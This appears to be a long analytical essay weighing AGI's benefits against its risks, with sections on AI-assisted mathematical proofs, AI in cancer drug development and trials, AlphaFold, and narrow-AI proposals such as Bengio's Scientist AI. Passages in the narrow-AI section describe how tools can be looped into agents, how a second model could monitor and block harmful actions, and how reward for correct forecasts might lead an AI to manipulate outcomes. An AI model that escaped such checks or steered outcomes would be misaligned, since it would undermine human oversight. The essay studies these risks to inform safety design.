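If an attempt costs $10, a check costs $1 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a correct answer costs $1,100. If a check costs $10,000, the same answer costs about $1 million, and even free attempts would hardly reduce that. Faster thinking brings rapid gains only where checking is also cheap.

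The check also has to be reliable. Suppose one proof in a thousand is right and a referee wrongly accepts one bad proof in a hundred. Out of a thousand proofs, the referee will accept the good one and about ten bad ones. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and they are almost always wrong. With Lean, mathematicians can take such a claim seriously without first trusting whoever made it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

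Nothing else forces a mathematician to wait, either. A proof doesn't require a laboratory or a vote in parliament, whereas a new drug has to go through clinical trials that take years. The feedback is immediate, as in Go, and developers can train an AI on it.

Translating an argument into Lean used to be a serious obstacle, and AI is removing it. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, work that people had expected to take years. Some fields are harder to formalise. In the Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow complained that facts too obvious to mention on paper, such as how quickly a machine can carry out a simple operation, are very complicated to formalise. OpenAI released a Lean proof of the result he used as an example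 before he published the post.

The main difficulty in mathematics may be shifting from finding proofs to understanding them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has used AI to write a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation but leaves out the proof of the crucial arithmetic bound. McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao,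 one of the world's leading mathematicians, as wanting the profession to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refining proofs.

### Has AI overtaken the research community?

One can read these results as showing that general AI is already better than a whole research community at proving theorems. Claude is a general-purpose system, also used for office work and programming, and it helped to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years. Few people expected this. Mowshowitz notes that Metaculus forecasts pointed to about 2035 just before the announcement. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in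 2050.

These dates suggest that AI brought the proof forward by many years, but the forecasters were predicting a world with AI in it, so we can't tell from their answers when people alone would have succeeded. Perhaps the best clue is a rival draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI over 12 years. The mathematician Ravi Vakil released it within hours of Alpöge's announcement, before a planned year of editing and review, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Readers using AI soon reported problems in the draft, which is more than 900 pages long, and Masullo says it is far from ready. If he can repair it, AI will have brought the proof forward by only a short time.

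Fortnow reports that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received before the October release, and that none of the results brought researchers closer to resolving P versus NP, which is roughly the question of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. No one has tested AI against the research community on equal terms. Because the systems learned from the community's papers, the autumn's results compare people alone with people and AI together. However, people working without AI had the same papers and had not found these proofs.

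On the other reading, AI achieved all this without a takeoff. Existing systems produced the results while people chose the problems and could switch the machines off, so the results raise the baseline, as they did in forecasting. Suppose a mathematician values a future with superintelligence at 100, one without any AI at 40, and one with the systems of 2026 at 70. The risk cutoff for going further is then 30%, compared with 60% if the alternative were people working without AI.

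An advocate of building can reply that people would have said something similar in 2025, and that the world would not have these theorems if AI development had stopped then. That is a good argument against assuming that progress has gone far enough, but it doesn't show that the next step will be as safe as the last or add as much. The two readings are compatible, but the second matters more for the decision about superintelligence, because the better today's AI is at mathematics, the less the field's future progress depends on building something more dangerous.

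In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky says the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If so, easy verification could help start a takeoff. Kai Williams thinks it is equally possible that the ability won't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that AI could keep solving the hardest problems while struggling to plan a wedding.

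### What the theorems are worth elsewhere

The immediate practical gains look small. Mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true and had written hundreds of papers about its consequences. Those consequences are now theorems, which matters a great deal to mathematicians but changes little for anyone who was already relying on them.

The new 3-SAT method is useless in practice. If its hidden constants were 1 and its logarithms were to base 2, it would be faster than the old 1.31^n methods only for problems with more than 10^160 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the programs engineers already use, which exploit patterns in real problems. For decades, the record methods for multiplying matrices have likewise saved work only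 on matrices too large for any computer.

AI's ability to prove theorems may be worth much more than the theorems themselves. Programmers use Lean to prove that software is free of certain errors, so making formal proofs easier to produce could make important programs safer. AI has also already helped theoretical physics. Matt von Hippel, a former physicist, challenged AI companies to carry out an enormous calculation in a simplified theory of particles, which he knew would be hard because he had tried something similar. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude did it within a month. But most of what people hope to get from AGI depends on things that nobody can check by computer alone, such as the results of experiments.

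## Cancer research: how much more intelligence would speed up medicine

A cure for cancer is one of the benefits AI companies promise most often. Cancer research is also a hard test of the idea that more intelligence speeds up progress, because nobody can be sure a cancer drug works without giving it to patients and waiting.

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI, the term he prefers to AGI, would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. His baseline is the progress human biologists would make without AI, so he is predicting that the same advances would arrive decades sooner.

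Amodei wants people to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, just as economists ask how much output one more unit of labour or land adds, which they call its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. In biology, he sees several limits on the value of intelligence: cells and animals grow slowly, good data are scarce, the body is extremely complicated, and trials involve a lot of bureaucracy. He expects these to hold AI back at first and AI to find ways around many of them later.

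Amodei is optimistic because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, and the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, working on many at once. He doubts it could fit a century of progress into a year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

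The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. Biologists also needed many sequenced genomes to work out what CRISPR did, so some of those 25 years went into collecting data.

### The cost of waiting

In her 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution*, the journalist Kelsey Piper considers the deaths that could result from delaying AI. About 150,000 people die every day, and she argues that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. The world now has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should therefore expect a good chance of one within years of such AI being built.

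A thousand times the effort may not bring a thousand times the progress. If the rate of progress grew with the cube root of effort, a thousand times the effort would make progress ten times as fast, which happens to match Amodei's figure. Nobody knows the true relationship, and it surely differs between designing a molecule and testing it.

At Piper's rate, 55 million people die during a year's delay, but only the deaths that AI would have prevented count against the delay. Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, according to a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI. That is almost 10 million a year. If AI would eventually halve that number, a year's delay would result in about 5 million more deaths, or 0.06% of the world's population. If every death counts equally, a delay that lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points would be worthwhile.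 Even if AI would have prevented all 55 million deaths, the threshold would be only 0.7 points. Piper wants to slow AI development, although her grandparents are in their nineties and faster AI may be their best chance of living much longer.

Slower AI progress might harm Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored. She carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and at 35 she had her ovaries removed to reduce her risk of cancer. Yet in a June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she hopes for delays. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, thinks researchers have barely begun to use the AI they have, and believes society is unprepared for the other effects of more powerful systems.

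One of her examples is Anthropic's release of Fable 5. The company feared people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. Anthropic called the restriction temporary, but it made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A system's danger can therefore reduce its benefits even if no disaster happens.

Pierson's choice deserves some weight because she has so much to gain from a cure. But a patient with a year to live could reasonably choose differently, since after even a short delay the cure might come too late to help.

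### What cancer researchers lack

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky argues that poor data, outdated regulation and bad incentives slow medical progress, not a shortage of intelligence. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

Biology has no complete set of rules from which to calculate a drug's effects, so an AI has to learn them from measurements. Javorsky reports that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate and that 97% of cures in mice fail in people. An AI trained on the published literature would learn its mistakes too. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, learned from a large, uniform collection of known structures, but Transformer points out that no such collection exists for cancer. Researchers can't watch a tumour's cells evolve in detail, because measuring the contents of a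 cell kills it.

Regulators usually judge a drug by its average effect, so one that works very well in 30% of patients may fail. Incentives can keep even a good drug off the market, and a more intelligent chemist would not solve that problem. Researchers used AI to discover the antibiotic halicin and validated it in 2020, but Javorsky says patients still can't get it because antibiotics make too little money.

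Her evidence that intelligence is not the constraint is weaker. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs approved each year hardly rose. But publishing more papers doesn't necessarily improve our understanding of disease, and most of those papers did not report the rare discoveries Amodei has in mind. Javorsky also describes cancer mortality as largely flat, but in the United States the age-adjusted death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991.

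If institutions were making no progress, AGI would have a low baseline to beat, which would strengthen the case for building it. Javorsky's argument works only if reform could restart progress. She thinks it could, and compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that investors were expected to spend on superintelligence in 2026. But if the data centres were cancelled, most of that money would probably not go to cancer research.

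Amodei's answer to the shortage of data is AI that acts as a virtual biologist, designing experiments and running them with robots or by telling people what to do. This would help, but Transformer quotes Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, as saying that robots still struggle with laboratory work that requires dexterity and constant small decisions. More laboratories could run more experiments in parallel, but a study that follows monkeys over their whole lives would still take just as long.

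### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to contribute to a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. If the results are good enough, they start trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

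| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 6% for drugs that enter trials. Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, puts it at about 10% in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She also gives a much higher average for phase 3, 57.8%, which would raise the 6% to 13%.

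Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). A drug typically spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026).

Suppose discovery takes 5 years, and trials and review take 8. If AI made discovery s times as fast, the whole process would be faster by a factor of

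13 / (5/s + 8).

Even if discovery were instant, the whole process would be only about 1.6 times (13/8) as fast. Trials are a bottleneck, a step that limits the overall speed however fast the other steps become.

Existing AI might already capture most of this gain. The Petrie-Flom Center describes an Anthropic model, unveiled in 2026, with tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If the whole discovery stage sped up that much, which is optimistic because the stage includes animal experiments, a new drug would take 8.5 years. A superintelligence that needed no time for discovery would save only another six months.

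But AI could also produce better drugs. If 100 drugs enter trials each year and 10% succeed, patients get 10 new drugs a year. If AI raised the success rate to 30%, they would get 30, even if trials took just as long.

Better candidates would also make each new drug much cheaper to develop. As with proofs, the cost of one success is the cost of making and checking one attempt, divided by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose it costs $10 million to find a drug candidate and $100 million to test it. With a 10% success rate, each approved drug costs $1.1 billion. Finding candidates for free would reduce this only to $1 billion, while raising the success rate to 30% would reduce it to about $370 million. The real saving from a higher success rate would be somewhat smaller, because more candidates would go on to the expensive later phases of testing.

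This is the best answer to the claim that trials make more intelligence useless, but nobody knows how to reach 30%. Teslo notes that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, and would need far more data from people to predict trial results with near certainty. Small early trials could supply this data, so she wants many more of them.

The extra drugs would still take eight years to reach patients after entering trials. Amodei expects a transformation in 5 to 10 years because he thinks a very good drug could get through trials in about a year, leaving time for a few tries. If each try took eight years, two in a row would take 16. His forecast therefore depends on the length of trials at least as much as on the ability of AI.

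### Can trials get shorter?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a large study can distinguish so small a benefit from chance.

The statistics support him. Take a trial that compares survival in two equal groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. By a standard formula, researchers must observe about 630 deaths to detect a drug that cuts the death rate by 20%, but only about 65 to detect one that halves it.

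How long it takes to observe 65 deaths depends on the disease. If half of untreated patients die within a year, a trial with 200 patients would reach 65 deaths in less than a year. If only 2% of untreated patients die each year, a trial with 1,000 patients would need more than four years. A highly effective drug could therefore get through trials quickly if it treated an aggressive cancer, but not if it prevented cancer or slowed ageing. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, but people catch and recover from Covid in weeks.

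Teslo warns that a high success rate in trials does not guarantee many new treatments, and gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Results in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Companies may also be staying away because cheap and fairly effective drugs already exist, but the example still supports Teslo's point.

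Researchers can avoid some of the waiting with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as bone density that predict whether a patient will benefit. According to a 2015 study cited by Teslo, the FDA relied on them for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half of those in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment.

A bad surrogate can mislead, since a tumour may shrink without the patient living longer. AI could look for better ones, but Transformer notes that to learn which measurements predict survival, AI needs data from the slow trials it is supposed to replace. Data from old trials would help if companies shared it. It took 12 years to get bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, and Teslo blames scattered data, a lack of funding and a slow approval process rather than the science.

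Amodei also suggests synthetic control arms, which use data on earlier patients in place of some or all of the people who would receive the old treatment. In a trial with two equal groups, this could halve the number of volunteers needed. It would speed up recruitment, but researchers would still have to follow the treated patients for just as long. The comparison could also mislead if the earlier patients had been sicker or had received worse care.

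According to the Petrie-Flom Center, whether AI could replace human testing altogether depends on what remains uncertain about a drug. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory analysis can sometimes make another trial of effectiveness unnecessary. For an Alzheimer's drug with a target that nobody has tested in people, no prediction can replace a trial. AI may eventually predict the effects of even such a drug well, but before relying on its predictions, regulators would have to compare them with the results of many real trials.

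Some tests are easier to replace. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky says that AI is already good at predicting whether a compound will be toxic, because large libraries record which earlier compounds harmed people. This could make some animal tests unnecessary and stop dangerous drugs before they are given to volunteers.

AI can also draft applications, choose hospitals for a trial and match patients to it, but Teslo expects only small gains from this unless the rules change too. Australia changed its rules without AGI, and most early trials there can now begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. The evidence is informal, but people in the industry told Teslo that this gets trials started about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews them first.

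### What AI has achieved so far

The most impressive recent result is in diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has several AI agents work like a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate what is wrong. A study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that it got 83% right, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet and 22% for doctors who could not. On emergency cases it scored 80%, against 47% for doctors.

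EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that these results came from a simulation, which did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. MAI-DxO also outperformed only generalist doctors working alone. In practice, specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and the system has not yet been shown to outperform them.

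The study supports using existing AI more than it supports the need to build AGI. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are no longer OpenAI's newest. If the result also holds in hospitals, people could get earlier diagnoses without further advances in AI. That would save lives for many cancers, but it would not help patients whose disease has no good treatment.

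Results for drugs are much more limited. No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, since its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Of the earlier candidates, one failed in phase 2 and another was dropped by its company in phase 1.

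We can learn almost nothing from two failures about whether AI improves the odds, since most drugs fail anyway. Suppose 20 AI-designed drugs went through trials. At the usual 10% success rate, about two would succeed, and the chance of six or more succeeding would be only about 1%. Six successes would therefore be good evidence of an improvement, but collecting that evidence could take most of a decade. Amodei conceded in 2026, in posts quoted by Transformer, that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

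### Which gains need AGI?

Combining the changes shows where AGI could make the most difference. The starting point is again 5 years of discovery, 8 years of trials and review, and a 10% success rate:

| Change | Years to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Discovery 10 times faster | 8.5 | 10 |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 10 |
| Trials and review twice as fast | 9 | 10 |
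| Discovery 10 times faster, trials and review twice as fast | 4.5 | 10 |
| Instant discovery, trials and review twice as fast, success rate tripled | 4 | 30 |

Existing AI can probably provide much of the faster discovery, as well as better diagnosis and toxicity prediction. Faster trials depend mostly on reforms to accept good surrogate endpoints, share data and remove duplicate reviews. Governments would also have to pay for useful drugs that companies can't sell at a profit. With these changes, AGI would shorten the wait by only another six months.

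The medical case for AGI therefore depends on finding drugs that are much more likely to work, and kinds of treatment that people would not otherwise find for decades. Amodei's argument about rare discoveries is most persuasive here, though making them might require understanding cancer far better than anyone does now. But existing AI may achieve some of this. If it raised the success rate from today's 10% to 20%, AGI that raised it further to 30% would add 10 approvals per 100 drugs, compared with 20 if existing AI brought no improvement.

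Reform would help patients whether or not anyone builds AGI, so it would raise the baseline against which AGI is compared. It would also make a successful AGI more valuable, because faster trials would let patients benefit sooner from any better drugs it designed.

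## AlphaFold and the proposal to build narrow AI instead

People who think the world could get most of AGI's benefits without building it often point to AlphaFold. Google DeepMind built this narrow AI to predict the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or make a plan, but two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing it.

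A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does and which drugs can act on it. DNA sequencing can identify the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Even so, since the 1970s researchers have published the structures of about 130,000 different proteins in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. At $100,000 each, replacing the collection would cost about $13 billion.

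AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, learned from this archive. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close in the folded protein.

Scientists also had a fair test in CASP, a contest that since 1994 has asked teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. The judges calculate the percentage of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), then average the four percentages. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, describe this as comparable to the accuracy of experiments.

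Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a publicly funded European institute, later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, although fewer than one in a thousand known protein sequences had a structure determined by experiment. AlphaFold is a success for human institutions as well as for narrow AI, because it depended on fifty years of shared data and on a contest that made it clear when the problem had been solved.

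### What AlphaFold changed

Scientists took up the predictions quickly, and Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than a baseline group of structural biologists. But Hill and Stein found that the field as a whole produced experimental structures at almost the same rate as before. These findings could both be true if the most productive researchers were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that they were. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers with similar earlier careers, which reduces this bias but may not remove it.

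Biologists use AlphaFold's predicted shapes as a starting point for interpreting experiments rather than as a replacement for them. This makes unfamiliar proteins easier to study. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. In Hill and Stein's data, basic research on proteins that had no structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one.

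Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research on these proteins, though their data are noisy and leave out much of what companies do privately. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, raised $5 billion in November but is still preparing its first drugs for clinical trials. In February the company reported that its newer models were more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. So narrow AI is still improving quickly, but its benefits for patients are mostly still to come, as one would expect given how long trials take.

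### Which property to leave out

Several writers want developers to build more systems like AlphaFold, or at least to stop short of AGI. They disagree about what makes AGI dangerous, so they would leave out different things:

| Proposal | What it withholds | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Karl von Wendt's narrow AI | Generality | Superhuman ability at particular tasks |
| Anthony Aguirre's Tool AI | The combination of high autonomy, generality and superhuman ability | Any two of these, with precautions |
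| Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI | Autonomy, by removing goals and limiting actions | Broad knowledge and superhuman ability |

In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023), von Wendt expects AlphaFold never to discover that staying switched on or gaining power would help it do its job, because it doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself. He thinks many specialised systems, working with each other and with people, could achieve almost anything we want. He concedes that they would do less than a superintelligence that shared human values, and might be harder and more expensive to develop.

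Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that the kinds of things a narrow AI will do are predictable. A chess program may make moves that no person could foresee, but it will only play chess. With a general system, even the kinds of things it will do are hard to foresee. Aguirre worries most about a general system that is also autonomous and better than the best people, because it could replace people altogether and they could not control it. He would allow, for example, a very capable adviser that only answers questions, or a general assistant of ordinary human ability.

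Aguirre also wants autonomous tools to come with guarantees, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other fields where safety is critical. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. So far, engineers can prove such things only for short programs and simple properties, but AI that is good at proofs could extend the method to much larger programs.

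Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would still be general and superhuman. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent and still have almost no means to act. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to give the probability that a statement is true.

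The system would have two parts. One would propose theories that might explain the available data, giving more weight to simpler theories and to those that fit the data better. The other would average the theories' predictions to answer a question. If someone wrote that a product is safe, the system would record that the person wrote this and estimate separately whether the product is safe.

Developers would train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers, because an AI rewarded when its forecasts come true might learn to make the world more predictable. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. One remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

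*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind. Roughly, a dangerous system would have to underestimate harm on many related questions at once, and nothing in its training would encourage that. If it had to make 20 such errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of making all 20 would be 1 in 10^20 if the errors were independent, but one in ten if they all came from a single blind spot. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that dangerous patterns of error are rare. It doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by poor data. The paper also specifies what the system that labels the data must do, but doesn't provide a finished method for building it.

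### Could these systems replace AGI?

Few fields have anything like the Protein Data Bank. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when a bottleneck is clearly defined and the data already exist, and many of the problems people most want to solve, including cancer, don't meet those conditions.

But institutions can create data. Replacing the protein structures would cost $13 billion, which is less than two years of the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget. Money would not speed up every kind of measurement, but governments could probably create more opportunities for systems like AlphaFold than they do now. A general AI would need much of the same data anyway.

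Narrow AI also needs someone to choose the question. Biologists posed the protein-folding problem half a century before AlphaFold solved it. Nobody could have trained a similar system to develop CRISPR gene editing before someone thought of the idea. If rare discoveries like this drive most progress in biology, as Amodei believes, narrow AI may miss the most valuable discoveries.

Aguirre replies that we already have millions of talented people to ask the questions. We don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist, he writes, because we have those. Bengio would let Scientist AI suggest the experiments it expects to reduce uncertainty most, and people would decide whether to run them. For example, if two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict different results is worth more than one for which they predict the same result. Bengio's proposal is a better answer for discovery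 than von Wendt's, because a system with broad knowledge can propose theories that span several fields.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are also a reason to withhold autonomy rather than generality. General models found them, so a rule against generality would probably have prevented many of them. A rule against autonomy might have prevented far fewer, because an AI can find a proof without acting in the outside world.

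A harder problem is that people can turn tools into agents. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this by asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A simple program could repeat these steps thousands of times a day. Von Wendt also admits that many narrow systems could combine into something like an AGI. Isomorphic Labs already combines its specialised models with AI agents, presumably because the combination is more useful.

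Bengio proposes having a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm from each answer or action and block it if the estimate is too high. Scientist AI could also supervise ordinary agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch and Scientist AI predicts the consequences. This check could make an agent much safer, but someone who wants an unrestricted agent can remove it, so Bengio and colleagues say that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

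General models have a commercial advantage as well. Suppose one costs $10 billion to develop and can do 1,000 kinds of work, while a specialised system for each kind would cost $50 million. The general model costs $10 million per kind of work, a fifth as much. A company that needs only one kind would be better off with the specialised system, but a company that wants to sell to everyone would not. Aguirre adds that the largest prize for developers is a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which they could capture by replacing workers. They would capture less by selling tools that leave a person in charge.

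Isomorphic's $5 billion shows that investors will also pay for specialised AI. Bengio and colleagues hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits safely. But if one country chose tools while others kept building AGI, it could make matters worse. In the discussion of Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Carl Shulman argues that if the United States held back alone, its rivals would catch up and everyone would have less time for safety work at the most dangerous stage. Matthew Barnett replies that the builders would die in a catastrophe too, so they already have strong reasons to be careful. That is true, but a company that counts only its own losses ignores nearly all the deaths it might cause. Tools can therefore replace AGI only if the leading developers agree to the change or governments enforce it.

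### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares would like smarter people to work on superintelligence before anyone builds it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their website, they argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Researchers don't know the right answers, so they couldn't train an AI to find them, and they couldn't tell whether its proposals were safe. A more intelligent person would still have roughly human motives, though not necessarily good ones.

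This would probably take decades. If parents selected embryos for intelligence, a child born in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053. The first gains might also be small. Suppose a genetic test could explain 10% of the variation in IQ, and parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. By a standard calculation, the child would score about 5 points higher on average than a child from an embryo chosen at random. Many people exceed the average by far more than that, and they haven't solved alignment. Larger gains would require editing many genes safely or repeating the selection over generations. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody knows how to do it on the scale required.

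Smarter people would improve the baseline by doing better science, and they might also make superintelligence safer to build. However, the plan depends on the rest of the world waiting for them. It also wouldn't help most people who are already old.

### How much a substitute lowers the cutoff

The cutoff rule shows how good a substitute would have to be. AGI adds A − B to the baseline. If narrow AI or Scientist AI could deliver a share f of that addition, the new baseline would be B + f(A − B), and the cutoff would become

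(1 − f)(1 − B/A).

The cutoff therefore falls by whatever share of the extra benefits the narrow tools deliver. If A is 100 and B is 40, the original cutoff is 60%. Tools that delivered half of the extra benefits would lower it to 30%, and tools that delivered nine-tenths would lower it to 6%.

This assumes the tools are safe. If tools worth 70 had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps because somebody assembled them into an agent, they would be worth 63, and the cutoff would rise from 30% to 37%. If the risk were about 43%, the tools would be no better than the original baseline of 40.

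Aguirre writes in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little", which means he expects f to be close to 1. That is plausible for problems like protein structure, where people know the question and have the data, but much less certain for discoveries that nobody has thought to look for.

An advocate of AGI can also argue that 100 is far too low a value for success. If superintelligence would be worth 1,000, even tools worth 94 would leave the cutoff at about 91%. Aguirre answers that humanity can use tools now and build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. Choosing tools would then delay those benefits, and he accepts that cures would come more slowly, too late for some patients.

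## Forecasts of explosive economic growth

People who value superintelligence far above anything narrow tools could deliver often have economic growth in mind. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1880. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that the coming decade could bring 30% or more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote both forecasts and suggest first asking how much richer people would be in 15 years, because yearly rates are easy to misjudge:

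| Yearly growth | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. Charles Jones assumes a milder 10% a year in his model of the tradeoff between growth and extinction risk. The baseline is also uncertain, since growth may not continue at 2% a year for another century.

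### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

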